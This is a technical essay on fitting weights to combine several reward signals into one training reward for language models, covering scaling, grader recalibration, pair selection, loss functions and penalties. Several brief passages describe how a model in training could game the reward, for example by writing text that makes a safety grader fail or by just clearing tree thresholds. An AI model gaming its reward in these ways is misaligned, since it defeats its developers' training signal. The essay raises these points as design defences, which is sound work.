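An ordinary regression without a penalty doesn't need the signals to be on a common scale. If we divide the reward model's score by 4, the regression makes that score's weight four times larger, and the ranking stays the same. Scale does matter for equal weights and for shrinkage, since both assume that a weight of 1 means about the same thing on every signal.

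Under equal weights, converting rule checks to z-scores makes the penalty for failing a check depend on how rare failures are. When half the responses fail a check, its standard deviation is 0.5 and failing lowers the score by 2 points. When 1% fail, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and failing lowers the score by about 10. A penalty that large may be fine for dangerous content, but it is absurd for a typo. Leaving the rule checks at 0 and 1 and rescaling only the continuous signals avoids the problem.

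Other scalings have drawbacks too. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) points out that replacing scores by ranks discards their magnitude, and that min–max scaling, which stretches each signal to run from 0 to 1, is sensitive to outliers. If one response scores −10 and the rest score between 0 and 2, min–max scaling squeezes the rest into the top sixth of the range. Capping the signal before scaling it, say at its 1st and 99th percentiles, reduces this effect.

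For a probability, log-odds may work better than the raw number. When a safety classifier's score rises from 0.98 to 0.998, the estimated risk falls from 2% to 0.2%. The raw score changes by only 0.018, while the log-odds rise from 3.9 to 6.2. Log-odds grow without limit in magnitude as the probability approaches 0 or 1, so they need a cap too. Clipping probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 keeps the log-odds within ±4.6.

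The sample used to scale the rewards also matters. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) computes each reward's mean and standard deviation on the current training batch, and *Arena-T2I Hard* computes them among the responses to a single prompt. With either method, the same response can get a different score when it is grouped with different responses, and a fitted weight has a different effect when these constants change. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which infers a user's weights on 16 to 29 rewards from pairwise choices, estimates the constants once on separate data. This is safer for fitted weights, provided that training uses the same constants.

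Some reward models give high scores to every response to an easy prompt and low scores to every response to a hard one. The overall standard deviation of their scores is then large even though two responses to the same prompt barely differ, so dividing by it makes the signal nearly irrelevant. Fitting and training both compare responses to the same prompt, so it is better to divide by the spread within prompts. *What Broke & Why* recommends checking what each term contributes to the sum as well as its coefficient, which would catch this mistake.

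### Recalibrating a grader's scores

Some graders use a scale differently from people, for example by giving almost everything a 4 or a 5. Quantile matching corrects this by replacing each grader score with the human score at the same percentile:

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

Here F_J(j) is the share of grader scores at or below j, and F_H⁻¹ gives the lowest human score at which the cumulative share of human scores reaches that value. Suppose a grader gives 60% of responses a 5, 30% a 4 and 10% a 3, while people give 20% of the same responses a 5, 30% a 4, 30% a 3, 15% a 2 and 5% a 1. A grader score of 4 becomes 3, because 40% of grader scores are 4 or below, and 20% of human scores are 2 or below while 50% are 3 or below. Likewise, 3 becomes 2, and 5 stays 5.

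The map never reverses the order of two responses on this one signal, though on a coarse scale it can create ties. But it can reverse their order in a sum:

| | Grader, raw | Grader, recalibrated | Reward model | Sum, raw | Sum, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Response B | 4 | 3 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Both before and after the change, the grader scores A higher and the reward model scores B higher. The sum switches from favoring B to favoring A because the gap between a 4 and a 5 from the grader has doubled. Increasing the grader's weight can't have the same effect, since it would also widen the gap between a 3 and a 4.

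*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared quantile matching with other ways of recalibrating language-model graders on five datasets. Quantile matching ranked first overall, with a median error of 0.53 points on a five-point scale, 31% lower than for raw scores. Recalibration corrected how the graders used the scale but did not improve how they ranked items, since the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 before and after.

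Quantile matching compares only the two distributions, so a grader that assigned scores at random could match the human distribution perfectly. The check against individual human labels therefore has to come first. Fitting a separate map for each signal also helps. No method calibrated well on the one dataset whose criteria change from item to item. The number of human labels wasn't the main constraint, since stopping after 200 labels typically left the error 5–6% above the best that the same run achieved.

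Subasic and colleagues tested scores for evaluation and did not add them together, so it is unclear how much recalibration would improve a fitted sum. I suspect it would help most with equal weights, because then nothing else corrects the scores' scale.

### Missing scores and near-duplicates

Graders sometimes return text without a readable score. Subasic and colleagues dropped these cases, which made up at most 2% of calls in their main experiments, though one small model failed up to 20% of the time. Dropping them is harmless enough in an evaluation, but in training every response needs a reward. Substituting the average score is risky because scores rarely go missing at random. If a safety grader refuses to score the worst responses, the average is far too high for them, and the model being trained may learn to write text that makes the grader fail. It is safer to retry and, if that fails,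 assign a low score.

When two signals measure almost the same thing, as two politeness graders do, equal weights count politeness twice. In a regression, the data determine the sum of the two weights but barely determine how to divide it, so both weights are unstable. Averaging the two signals or dropping the less accurate one solves this. Overlap should be measured by correlating the signals' score differences between the two responses in each pair, because two signals can rise and fall together across prompts and still rank the two responses in a pair differently.

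### What to ask the raters

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for collecting pairwise comparisons instead of ratings, which is that people find comparisons easier and make them more reliably. However, some judges favour whichever response they see first. Shen and colleagues had simulated users judge every pair in both orders and kept only the choices that agreed. Doing this with people doubles the number of judgments needed, so randomising the order is a reasonable substitute. Discarding inconsistent choices also removes many of the pairs that are hard to decide, which makes the remaining labels look more consistent than people's judgments are.

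Raters can give one overall verdict or a verdict on each rule, but only the overall verdict shows how they weigh one quality against another. In the research-plan study, experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of overall judgments. They preferred them in 77% of judgments on meeting the requirements, but in only 36% of those on feasibility.

When human verdicts on single rules are used to check the graders, raters need strict instructions. Goel and colleagues found that their experts were lenient, marking a rubric item as satisfied even when a plan addressed it imperfectly. A grader that requires full compliance would look inaccurate when compared with such labels.

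### Rater disagreement and biased labels

If people disagree about a pair, no reward can match all of them. Suppose a randomly chosen rater picks the more popular response with probability 0.8 on every pair. A perfect combined reward, which always picks the more popular response, then matches a single rater on 80% of pairs. Two raters match each other on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs.

In practice, a team measures how often two raters agree, a, and uses it to estimate the highest achievable agreement with a single rater. If raters judge independently, this maximum lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. For a = 68%, it is between 68% and 80%. It is 68% when raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 80% when they disagree equally on every pair. A held-out agreement of 70% might therefore be close to the maximum or well below it, and the team can't tell which without giving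 at least some pairs to several raters.

Taking the majority of three raters raises the ceiling. In the example, the majority picks the more popular response 90% of the time. But majority voting treats disagreement as error. If a third of users prefer short answers, it drops that preference from the data whenever the raters who share it are outvoted.

The weights depend on how preferences differ between pairs, and even experts may not agree on those differences. Goel and colleagues gave each of 100 research goals to three experts, who each spent 45 minutes comparing the trained model's plan with another. If every expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan regardless of what the plans said, all three would agree on about 37 goals, 34 of them in its favour. They actually agreed on 33, with 31 in its favour. The experts clearly preferred the trained model, but there is little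 sign that they agreed on which goals it handled better. With only 100 goals, modest agreement could go unnoticed.

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when graders or raters go wrong in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*. They fitted two aggregators, a small neural network and a sum of smooth curves (one per signal), to predict labels for 2,000 examples from the scores of ten graders. The labels came from language models playing 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a CEO, so the results concern simulated people. They evaluated the aggregators by R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain.

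The sum of curves reached an R² of 0.575 when one random persona labeled each example and 0.695 when the label was the average of all 14 personas, probably because the average is less noisy.

Sprejer and colleagues then distorted the graders' scores without changing their order, for example by making graders harsher or more generous. The plain average lost up to 40% of its R², while the fitted aggregators stayed fairly stable. They explain that the fitted aggregators learn a calibration for each grader. That would correct for distortions present during fitting, but the aggregator would need refitting if a grader's prompt changed afterwards.

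Contaminated labels did more harm. Random noise was tolerable, and R² stayed above 0.50 when it affected 30% of the labels. But R² fell below 0.40 when half the labels came from personas that consistently rated too high or too low, or that compressed their ratings into the range from 2 to 8.

This result probably overstates the danger for preference pairs, because R² penalises predictions on the wrong scale even if their order is right, and the study reported no measure of ranking. Comparisons by a single rater remove both of these biases, but not tastes that raters share. If most raters are impressed by long answers, the regression will reward length, and a test set from the same raters won't reveal the problem. The best protection is a small sample judged by other people, with more time per pair.

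### Which pairs to label

Most of the pairs should come from the model the team intends to train, because those are the responses the reward will have to rank. Rare but serious failures need separate treatment. If one response in 200 is dangerous, 300 random pairs contain about three dangerous responses, and the weight on the safety classifier depends on those three. In the simulated-persona study, the harmlessness grader contributed almost nothing to the predictions, possibly because few of the responses were harmful. A team can add failures by searching logs, attacking the model or writing them on purpose, as OpenAI did.

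Among ordinary pairs, some are worth far more than others. A pair with equal values on every signal teaches nothing about the weights, since its predicted reward gap is zero whatever they are. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the general formula. The Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights, is a sum over pairs of

p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

where d is the list of differences in the signals and p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. For a single weight, a pair contributes p(1 − p) times the squared difference in that signal. With two signals and both weights at 1:

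| Differences in the two signals | Predicted chance that A wins | Information about each weight |
|---|---|---|
| +2 and −2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| +2 and +2 | 98% | 0.07 |
| +0.1 and −0.1 | 50% | 0.0025 |
| 0 and 0 | 50% | 0 |

The best pairs are those on which the signals conflict strongly. When both signals score A higher, almost any sensible weights predict the same winner, so the human verdict adds little. The third row shows an exception to the popular rule of thumb that near-ties in reward are the most informative pairs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* favours such pairs, but a near-tie between two almost identical responses is useless for fitting weights.

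A set made up entirely of pairs like the one in the top row would also be incomplete, because it determines only the difference between the two weights. D-optimal selection avoids this by choosing the set of pairs that maximises the determinant of the total information matrix. The determinant is zero if the set leaves any combination of weights untested.

### Active selection

Computing p requires weights, so active selection works in rounds. Each round consists of labeling a few pairs, fitting the weights, and choosing for the next round the pairs that would be most informative under those weights.

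Choosing which pairs to compare can greatly reduce the number of judgments needed. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) represents each user's taste as a weighted sum of base reward functions learned from other users, and fits a new user's weights by penalised logistic regression. After each answer, the method finds the direction in which the weights are least certain and steers a language model to write two responses that differ along it. With 15 such pairs, it predicted preferences as well as with more than 40 random ones.

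Most of the labels in those experiments were simulated. The researchers also recruited 28 volunteers and learned each person's weights from 15 comparisons. The volunteers then preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's in 67% of cases. This part of the study had no random-selection group, so it did not test whether the 2.7-fold saving holds for people. The saving may also be smaller for a team that chooses from a fixed pool of responses instead of writing new ones as needed.

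Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from active selection. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with AI judges and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection did not consistently improve win rates, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. But their method selected pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward, which is close to the opposite of what the information formula recommends, and they were training a whole language model rather than a few dozen weights. The result is a good reason to include a random baseline, but only weak evidence against active selection for fitting a weighted sum.

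Informative pairs can be hard to judge because people must trade off many qualities at once. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) restricted selection to pairs that differ in at most two features. They worked on control problems such as insulin dosing, with simulated or AI-generated labels, and left open whether people would find the comparisons easier.

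Redundant signals also made active selection less effective in their experiments. With a small set of designed features, the rank correlation between the learned reward and the true one was 0.74 for one insulin objective and 0.71 for another. With the raw observations, many of them redundant, it fell to 0.44 and 0.07. The selection method kept choosing pairs that differed in irrelevant features, where uncertainty was high but resolving it did not help. This is a good reason to merge near-duplicate signals before choosing any pairs.

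*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that choose the rater and the pair together, so that, for example, a medical question goes to someone who can answer it.

### Splitting the judgments by prompt

The team needs to divide the judgments into three parts: one for fitting the weights, one for choosing among versions (such as different amounts of shrinkage), and a final test set that is used once. The sizes of the parts depend on the total number of judgments. The team should split them by prompt, so that all the responses to a prompt go into the same part.

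Splitting the judgments by pair would leak information between the fitting and test sets. Four responses to one prompt make six pairs, so a random split would often put the same response in both sets. The weights could then do well on the test set because they suit those particular responses. SummEval, one of the datasets in the quantile-matching study, has 1,600 summaries of 100 articles, so holding out 30% of the summaries at random would leave practically every article with summaries in both sets.

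Paraphrases of a prompt, and prompts from the same template or conversation, should stay together too. Prompts used to tune the graders belong in the fitting part, as do prompts used to compute the scaling constants, unless those constants come from separate data. Shen and colleagues used separate inputs for scaling, collecting choices and testing. If the weights are meant for people other than the raters, the test set also needs new raters, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' test set.

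The final test prompts should be randomly sampled from real use. Actively chosen pairs are unusually close and added failures are unusually bad, so held-out agreement on either is a poor measure of agreement on ordinary requests. A separate test set of serious failures is still useful, but its score should be reported separately.

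## Choosing a model and fitting the weights

Fitting the weights means choosing a loss function, which measures how badly a set of weights disagrees with the human judgments, and finding the weights that minimise it. For a gold set of preference pairs, logistic regression with a penalty on the weights is usually the best first choice. Other models are better for ratings, for rankings produced by written rules, and for gold sets with fewer labels than signals.

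### Least squares on ratings

If people rated single responses, one can choose an intercept b and the weights to minimise the sum, over all responses, of

(rating − b − w1·s1 − ... − wd·sd)²

This assumes that the steps of the rating scale are equally large. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Rubric* that, as a result, predicting a human rating of 1.4 when the true rating is 1 counts as just as bad as predicting 2.6 when it is 3. Ordered logistic regression avoids the assumption by estimating the thresholds between neighbouring ratings, which adds a few parameters.

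Differences between prompts are a more serious problem. Suppose two responses to an easy prompt have length scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and ratings of 6 and 7, while two responses to a hard prompt have length scores of 0.3 and 0.2 and ratings of 2 and 3. Least squares on all four gives length a weight of +6.2, because the easy prompt got longer responses and higher ratings. But on both prompts people preferred the shorter response. Giving each prompt its own intercept changes the weight to −10, which is the one to use because training compares responses to the same prompt. Similarly, an intercept for each rater removes differences in how severely they rate.

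### Logistic regression on preference pairs

For preference pairs, let d1, d2 and so on be the signals of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, and let g = w1·d1 + w2·d2 + ... be the gap in combined reward. Logistic regression minimises the sum over pairs of

log(1 + e^(−g))

which is the Bradley–Terry loss. It assumes that the probability of each choice depends only on g. This is unlikely to be quite true, since people probably find it harder to weigh a large gain in safety against a large loss in helpfulness than to compare two nearly identical responses, even if g is the same.

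The regression should have no intercept. An intercept adds a constant to every gap, which would make the first response in a pair the predicted favourite even if the two responses were identical. Many software packages include an intercept by default. If the data file always lists the preferred response first, the intercept alone can explain every choice, and the weights come out close to zero.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included an intercept when predicting which of two responses a language model would choose. This makes sense for judges that may favour whichever response comes first, but the intercept then describes the judge's bias, so it should not become part of a reward.

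Ties can count as half a win for each response, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat them. Cao and colleagues left their 3,092 tied pairs out of the fits to outside labels. Leaving ties out is simpler, but it discards evidence that the two responses are close in quality.

If some set of weights puts every pair in the right order, doubling those weights always lowers the loss, so the regression has no finite solution. This happens easily with many signals and few pairs. A penalty on large weights keeps the solution finite.

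The size of the fitted weights also depends on how consistent the raters are. If people choose a response with a certain advantage 73% of the time, the regression makes that advantage worth 1 point. If less careful raters choose it only 62% of the time, it is worth 0.5 points. The ratios between the weights can be the same, but the second reward would give a training signal half as strong, so the team may want to rescale the reward before training.

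### Hinge and squared hinge

The hinge loss, which OpenAI used on its rule-ranked completions, is max(0, m − g) for a margin m. Squaring this expression gives the squared hinge loss. With a margin of 1, the three losses for a single pair are:

| Gap g | Logistic | Hinge | Squared hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 3 | 9 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

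Under the squared hinge, a pair that is wrong by two points adds as much loss as nine pairs with no gap, compared with about three under the other two losses. In a human gold set, some of the pairs that look badly wrong are mislabelled, and the squared hinge lets those few pairs shift the weights a lot. It is better suited to rankings that follow written rules, where a large error is usually a real error rather than a wrong label.

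Logistic regression also gives probabilities, which one can check on new pairs. Among pairs where the predicted response has a probability of 73%, people should choose that response about 73% of the time. The hinge losses don't give probabilities, but they directly penalize leads below a set minimum, which is useful when the reward has to outweigh another term in the sum.

### Weights from each grader's accuracy

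Sometimes the signals are votes by several graders on the same question, namely which of two responses is better. If the graders' errors are independent, there is no need to fit the weights jointly. By Bayes' rule, a vote from a grader that is right with probability p multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each vote has the weight

log(p / (1 − p))

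A grader that is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 2.20. So the 90% grader outweighs five 60% graders that all disagree with it. Li (2026) shows in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that these weights give the best possible decisions if the graders' errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand.

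With few labels, a grader may be right every time by luck, and the formula would give it an infinite weight. Li's smoothed version is log((c + 1)/(n − c + 1)) for c correct votes out of n. A grader that is right three times out of three then gets a weight of 1.39, and one that is right thirty times out of thirty gets 3.43.

A grader that is right only 30% of the time gets a weight of −0.85, so its votes count in reverse. In theory it is as useful as a grader that is right 70% of the time. A negative weight may be fine for evaluation, but it is risky in a training reward, because the model would be rewarded for whatever that grader scores low, and we may not know why the grader was wrong on the gold set.

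The assumption that graders make independent errors is weak, because graders built on similar language models tend to make similar mistakes. In an extreme case, three of the graders are copies of one that is 80% accurate. Each vote multiplies the odds by 4, so together they give odds of 64 to 1, or 98% confidence, although they are right only 80% of the time. Recalibrating the total score can correct the excess confidence, but the copies still have three times the influence they should relative to the other graders. A regression on all the votes together can correct that if there are enough labels.

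Li tested whether weak graders are worth keeping, using four benchmarks with known answers and panels of 38 to 174 graders or reward models. Half the pairs were used for fitting. After recalibration, the full panel usually gave better probabilities than its five most accurate members. On RewardBench 2, the full panel's average log loss was 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the top five. But dropping weak graders often improved accuracy, which matters more here because a combined reward has to rank responses. The study is therefore not a strong reason to keep every weak signal.

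### Partial least squares for many overlapping signals

With 60 signals and 80 labels, ordinary regression is hopeless. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, use partial least squares for this situation. Let X be the table of z-scored signals, with one row per response, and y the list of human labels. The method finds the weights w, with their squares adding up to 1, that maximise

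cov(Xw, y)²

It then computes one score t = Xw for each response and predicts the label as β·t, where β = (t·y)/(t·t). For preference pairs, X can hold the signal differences and y the choices, coded as +1 or −1.

With a single score t, each signal's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the labels, regardless of the other signals. Because the method doesn't have to separate the effects of overlapping signals, the weights are stable.

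However, partial least squares counts duplicates twice. Suppose two identical politeness graders and an unrelated correctness grader each have a correlation of 0.5 with the labels. Partial least squares gives each grader a weight of 0.3, so politeness gets 0.6 in total and correctness gets 0.3. The best least-squares weights would be 0.5 for politeness in total and 0.5 for correctness, so it is still worth merging near-duplicates before fitting.

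### Penalties and constraints

A ridge penalty adds the following term to the loss:

λ·((w1 − v1)² + ... + (wd − vd)²)

Here v1 to vd are default weights, and λ controls how strongly the fit pulls towards them. For least squares with one z-scored signal, n labels and an unpenalised estimate u, the result is a weighted average:

w = (n·u + λ·v) / (n + λ)

If u is 0.8, the default v is 0.2 and λ is 50, then 50 labels give a weight of 0.5 and 450 labels give 0.74.

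The most common default to shrink the weights toward is zero. If the main reward model has a fixed coefficient outside the penalty, as in OpenAI's fit, shrinking the other weights to zero leaves only the reward model. If no coefficient is fixed, zero is a poorer default, since a reward of zero for everything is useless. The ratios between the weights also change as the penalty grows. In a least-squares fit, they approach those of single-score partial least squares, so a very strong ridge penalty counts duplicates twice, as that method does.

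Another natural default is equal weights. To find their common size, one can fit a single weight to the average of all the signals, then divide it by the number of signals. The penalty then applies only to each weight's difference from that value. The defaults could also be weights fitted to a broader group of prompts, as in a hierarchical model.

Another option is to require non-negative weights, once every signal is defined so that higher is better. Without this constraint, a desirable signal that overlaps with another can get a negative weight. If detail and completeness nearly always rise together in the gold set, weights of +1.4 and −0.6 may predict the human choices about as well as +0.4 and +0.4. This does little harm as long as the reward only scores responses like those in the gold set. In training, however, a model could increase its reward by adding detail to the first half of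 an answer and leaving out the rest. The constraint is therefore more valuable for a training reward than its effect on held-out agreement would suggest.

When the combined reward corrects an existing reward model, one can fix that model's coefficient at 1, as OpenAI did. In logistic regression, this means including the difference between the two responses' reward model scores as a fixed term. This assumes that one point on the reward model's scale affects the current raters' choices as much as it affected those in the model's training data. It is safer to fit a coefficient for the reward model too, then divide all the weights by it. If the reward model gets 0.5 and a refusal check gets 1, a refusal is worth two points on the reward model's scale. The division only works if the reward model's coefficient is clearly above zero.

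### Two pairs worked by hand

Suppose the combined reward is the reward model's score plus w1 times a refusal check plus w2 times a disallowed-content score, and the better response should lead by at least 1 point. There are two pairs:

| Better response minus worse response | Reward model | Refusal check | Disallowed content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompt: refusal minus harmful answer | −2 | +1 | −1 |
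| Safe prompt: helpful answer minus refusal | +0.5 | −1 | 0 |

On the unsafe prompt, the refusal's lead is −2 + w1 − w2. For this to be at least 1, we need

w1 − w2 ≥ 3

Many weights satisfy this, including (3, 0), (0, −3) and (10, 7), which rewards disallowed content. The pair determines only the difference between the weights, because both signals change at once. A weak ridge penalty towards zero would select (1.5, −1.5), the weights with the smallest sum of squares.

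The even split comes from the penalty and the units. If the disallowed-content score ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the same penalty would give weights of about 0.03 and −0.30, and almost all of the correction would come from disallowed content. A thousand more pairs with the same differences wouldn't determine the split. A single pair comparing a refusal with a vague but harmless reply would help more, because the two replies differ only on the refusal check.

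Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a test that would detect this problem. They assume that the labels contain no errors and consider all the weights that satisfy every pair and whose absolute values sum to no more than a set limit. They then compute the lowest and highest gap that these weights could give a new pair. With a limit of 10, the unsafe pair allows w1 to be anywhere from −3.5 to 10, so we can't tell whether refusing should raise or lower the reward. One mislabelled pair can leave no weights that satisfy every pair, so their method needs consistent labels, while hinge and logistic losses tolerate some errors.

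The safe prompt adds a second condition. The helpful answer's lead there is 0.5 − w1, which must also be at least 1, so w1 can be at most −0.5. The first condition then requires w2 to be at most −3.5. The smallest weights that satisfy both pairs are (−0.5, −3.5). The possible range of w1 has shrunk to between −3.5 and −0.5, so the weights look much better determined.

But the pooled weights penalise refusals on every prompt, including unsafe ones, where the disallowed-content score has to outweigh the penalty. Suppose the grader gives another harmful answer an uncertain score of 0.5 instead of 1, with everything else unchanged. Under the first weights, the refusal still leads by −2 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 0.25. Under the pooled weights, its lead becomes −2 − 0.5 + 1.75 = −0.75, so the harmful answer gets the higher reward. This problem doesn't show up in the fitting loss, which is zero because both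 original pairs have the required margin.

The first weights are no better as a general rule, since they score the refusal 1 point higher on the safe prompt. A single weight can't reward a refusal on one prompt and penalize it on the other. Fitting the prompts separately gives (1.5, −1.5) for unsafe prompts and (−0.5, 0) for safe ones. This is why it made sense for OpenAI to use separate weights for each response type. However, each type needs its own labels, and a person or program has to classify every prompt correctly.

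### Interaction terms

Another way to give the two prompts different weights is to add an interaction term, a signal that is the product of two others. Here the term would be the refusal check multiplied by 1 for safe prompts and 0 for unsafe ones. With weights of 1.5 on refusal, −1.5 on disallowed content and −2 on the product, both pairs have a lead of exactly 1. A signal for prompt type alone would cancel out within each pair.

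One has to compute the product for each response before taking the difference. If both responses are friendly but only the first is correct, the product of "friendly" and "correct" is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so the difference is 1. Multiplying the differences instead gives 0 × 1 = 0, which loses the interaction.

Twenty signals have 190 pairwise products, far more than a small gold set can support. It is better to add a few products, each for a specific reason. In *MetaMetrics*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2024) found that a plain weighted sum of signals agreed better with human scores than a weighted sum of products of two signals. In the judge-panel study, Zhu and colleagues had to build artificial data with a six-way interaction to show the full benefit of a table with a separate prediction for each pattern of grader outputs.

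### Boosted trees and Gaussian processes

Boosted trees can find interactions that nobody specified. The method fits a small decision tree to the labels, then repeatedly adds another tree fitted to the remaining errors. The combined reward is the sum of all the trees, so it can contain thresholds ("length only matters above 500 words") and combinations of signals.

Winata and colleagues compared boosted trees with an ordinary weighted sum. The signals were existing automatic metrics, such as word overlap with a reference text, or the scores of existing reward models. For the weighted sum, the team wanted the weights that gave the highest rank correlation with human scores. Methods that follow a slope don't work here, because most small changes to a weight don't alter any ranking, so the correlation stays flat and then jumps. Instead, the team tried some weights, measured the correlation,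 and used a Gaussian process to predict the correlation for untried weights and choose which to try next.

| Task and measure | Equal weights | Fitted weighted sum | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, simple metrics (rank correlation) | 0.151 | 0.174 | 0.210 |
| Question answering (rank correlation) | 0.449 | 0.512 | 0.536 |
| Translation with a reference text (average of several measures) | 0.824 | 0.819 | 0.825 |
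| Chatbot preferences, RewardBench (accuracy) | 92.5% | 93.5% | 92.9% |

The trees helped most with summaries and question answering. Adding stronger metrics based on language models to the summary task removed their advantage, and the trees scored 0.424 against 0.433 for the weighted sum. With only the best two metrics, the trees led again, 0.447 to 0.437. In translation, a simple weighted average scored 0.827, higher than either fitted method.

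RewardBench is the closest of these tasks to a chatbot reward. The fitted sum improved on equal weights by 1 point and the trees by 0.4, even though Winata and colleagues fitted both to public collections with tens of thousands of preference pairs. The trees were better than the fitted sum on difficult chat prompts (89.7% against 86.2%) and safety (92.2% against 90.7%), but worse on ordinary chat and reasoning. The team measured how well each method predicted preferences, but did not train a language model on the result.

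Boosted trees can fail badly with few labels. When Ryan and colleagues applied them to the MetaMetrics signals, the rank correlation with human judgments was −0.21 on a dataset of 100 product descriptions and −0.12 on one of 72 travel plans. The signals were not designed for these tasks, so the small number of labels may not be the only cause.

Trees also have drawbacks as training rewards. Their output is flat between thresholds, so improving a response often doesn't raise its reward. The output jumps at each threshold, which rewards the model being trained for getting just past it. A tree fitted directly to the differences within pairs may also rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Scoring each response separately and then comparing the scores prevents such cycles.

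### A neural network adapted to each rater

Hashemi and colleagues combined signals with a small neural network that has separate weights for each human rater. The task was to predict how satisfied a person would be with a conversation between a user and an IT-help chatbot. A language model answered nine questions about each conversation, on matters such as naturalness, citations, conciseness and overall satisfaction, and the signals were its probabilities for each possible answer. In every layer, the network computes

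output = σ((W + Wa)·input)

where W is a table of weights shared by all raters, Wa is a table of adjustments for rater a, and σ is a fixed non-linear function.

They trained the network on 741 questionnaires about 250 synthetic conversations, with each of the 24 raters filling in about 31. They then tested it on 223 real conversations with 13 of the same raters, who scored their satisfaction from 1 to 4.

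| Prediction of a rater's satisfaction | Typical error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the average | 0.82 | none |
| The language model's own overall score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Network without rater adjustments | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Full network | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Adjusting for each rater made a bigger difference than any other design choice the team tested. Each of the 741 questionnaires had up to nine answers, so there were more than 741 labels. The team first trained the network to predict all nine answers, then only overall satisfaction. Without the first stage, the error was 0.53 instead of 0.42. The result was already reasonably good with a fifth of the questionnaires, and had almost stopped improving by four-fifths.

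Much of the benefit seems to come from correcting for differences in how people use the rating scale. In a separate test, the team gave the network each rater's actual answers to the eight specific questions. Without rater adjustments, the error was 0.39. Correcting each rater's scale with a simple rising curve reduced it to 0.30, and adjusting the whole network reduced it to 0.29. The correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.65 and then to 0.72 across the same three versions, so real differences in what people value may matter more than the errors suggest.

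So least squares with an intercept for each rater is worth trying before building such a network, because it needs one extra number per person instead of hundreds. Preference pairs avoid the problem of scale altogether. Unless each user gets a different model, the training reward has to be the same for every rater, so the team would have to average the predictions over some group of raters and again decide whose preferences count. Hashemi and colleagues did not test the network as a training reward.

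### Fitted weights or a written rubric

A simpler alternative to fitting weights is to write the criteria into a grader model's prompt and ask for an overall verdict. Cao and colleagues compared the two. They had language models judge pairs of responses from 17 public datasets on 87 attributes, such as clarity and factual accuracy, asking about each attribute separately and showing the responses in both orders. For each model and dataset, they fitted 87 weights to the dataset's own preference labels and picked the six attributes with the largest weights. They then tested both writing those six into the prompt and refitting weights for them alone.

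| Grader model | Its own verdict | Six criteria in the prompt | Six fitted weights | 87 fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% | 66.83% | 68.58% | 69.49% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% | 68.14% | 70.94% | 71.58% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% | 73.33% | 73.26% | 74.29% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91% | 68.07% | 70.69% | 72.04% |

On held-out pairs, agreement with the labels was 1.75 to 2.80 points higher with fitted weights than with the written criteria for three of the four models. It was 0.07 points lower for the fourth, which was the most accurate grader without any adaptation. Using six attributes gave most of the improvement that using 87 did.

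This is good evidence for fitting weights, but not for fitting them to a small gold set. The median dataset had 2,131 pairs for fitting, and choosing the six attributes used all of them. The labels came from people in nine datasets, from AI models in two and from benchmark designers in six. Fitted weights also take more compute to use, since six attributes in two orders require 12 model calls per pair.

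The RM-Bench dataset makes fitting look better than it is. In the pairs that the team used, the correct response was always plain and the wrong one more elaborate, so fitting could raise agreement just by penalising elaborate answers. Across 21 grader models, fitting all 87 weights raised agreement on this dataset from 65% to 94%. But RM-Bench makes up only 2.4% of the test pairs in the comparison with written criteria, so even a 30-point advantage there would add about 0.7 points overall.

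On JudgeBench, which tests whether graders recognise correct answers, fitting reduced average agreement by 2.35 points. Agreement for the grader Kimi-K3 fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. The fitted sum used only the attribute judgments and dropped the grader's overall verdict, which was very accurate here. Keeping the overall verdict, or a reward model's score, as one of the signals is a sensible precaution. The dataset also had only 463 pairs for fitting 87 weights, so some of the drop may be due to overfitting.

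Cao and colleagues also compared fitting the weights with fine-tuning the grader. With 256 labels per dataset, fitted weights did better on all four models, by 1.50 to 5.35 points. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better on three of the four. The researchers ran each fine-tuning setup only once, but the pattern is to be expected, since a few dozen weights need fewer labels than a language model but cannot capture as much.

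These comparisons suggest starting with a simple model and changing it only for a specific reason:

| Human judgments | Signals | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of several responses per prompt | Clearly fewer than the ratings | Least squares with intercepts for prompts and raters |
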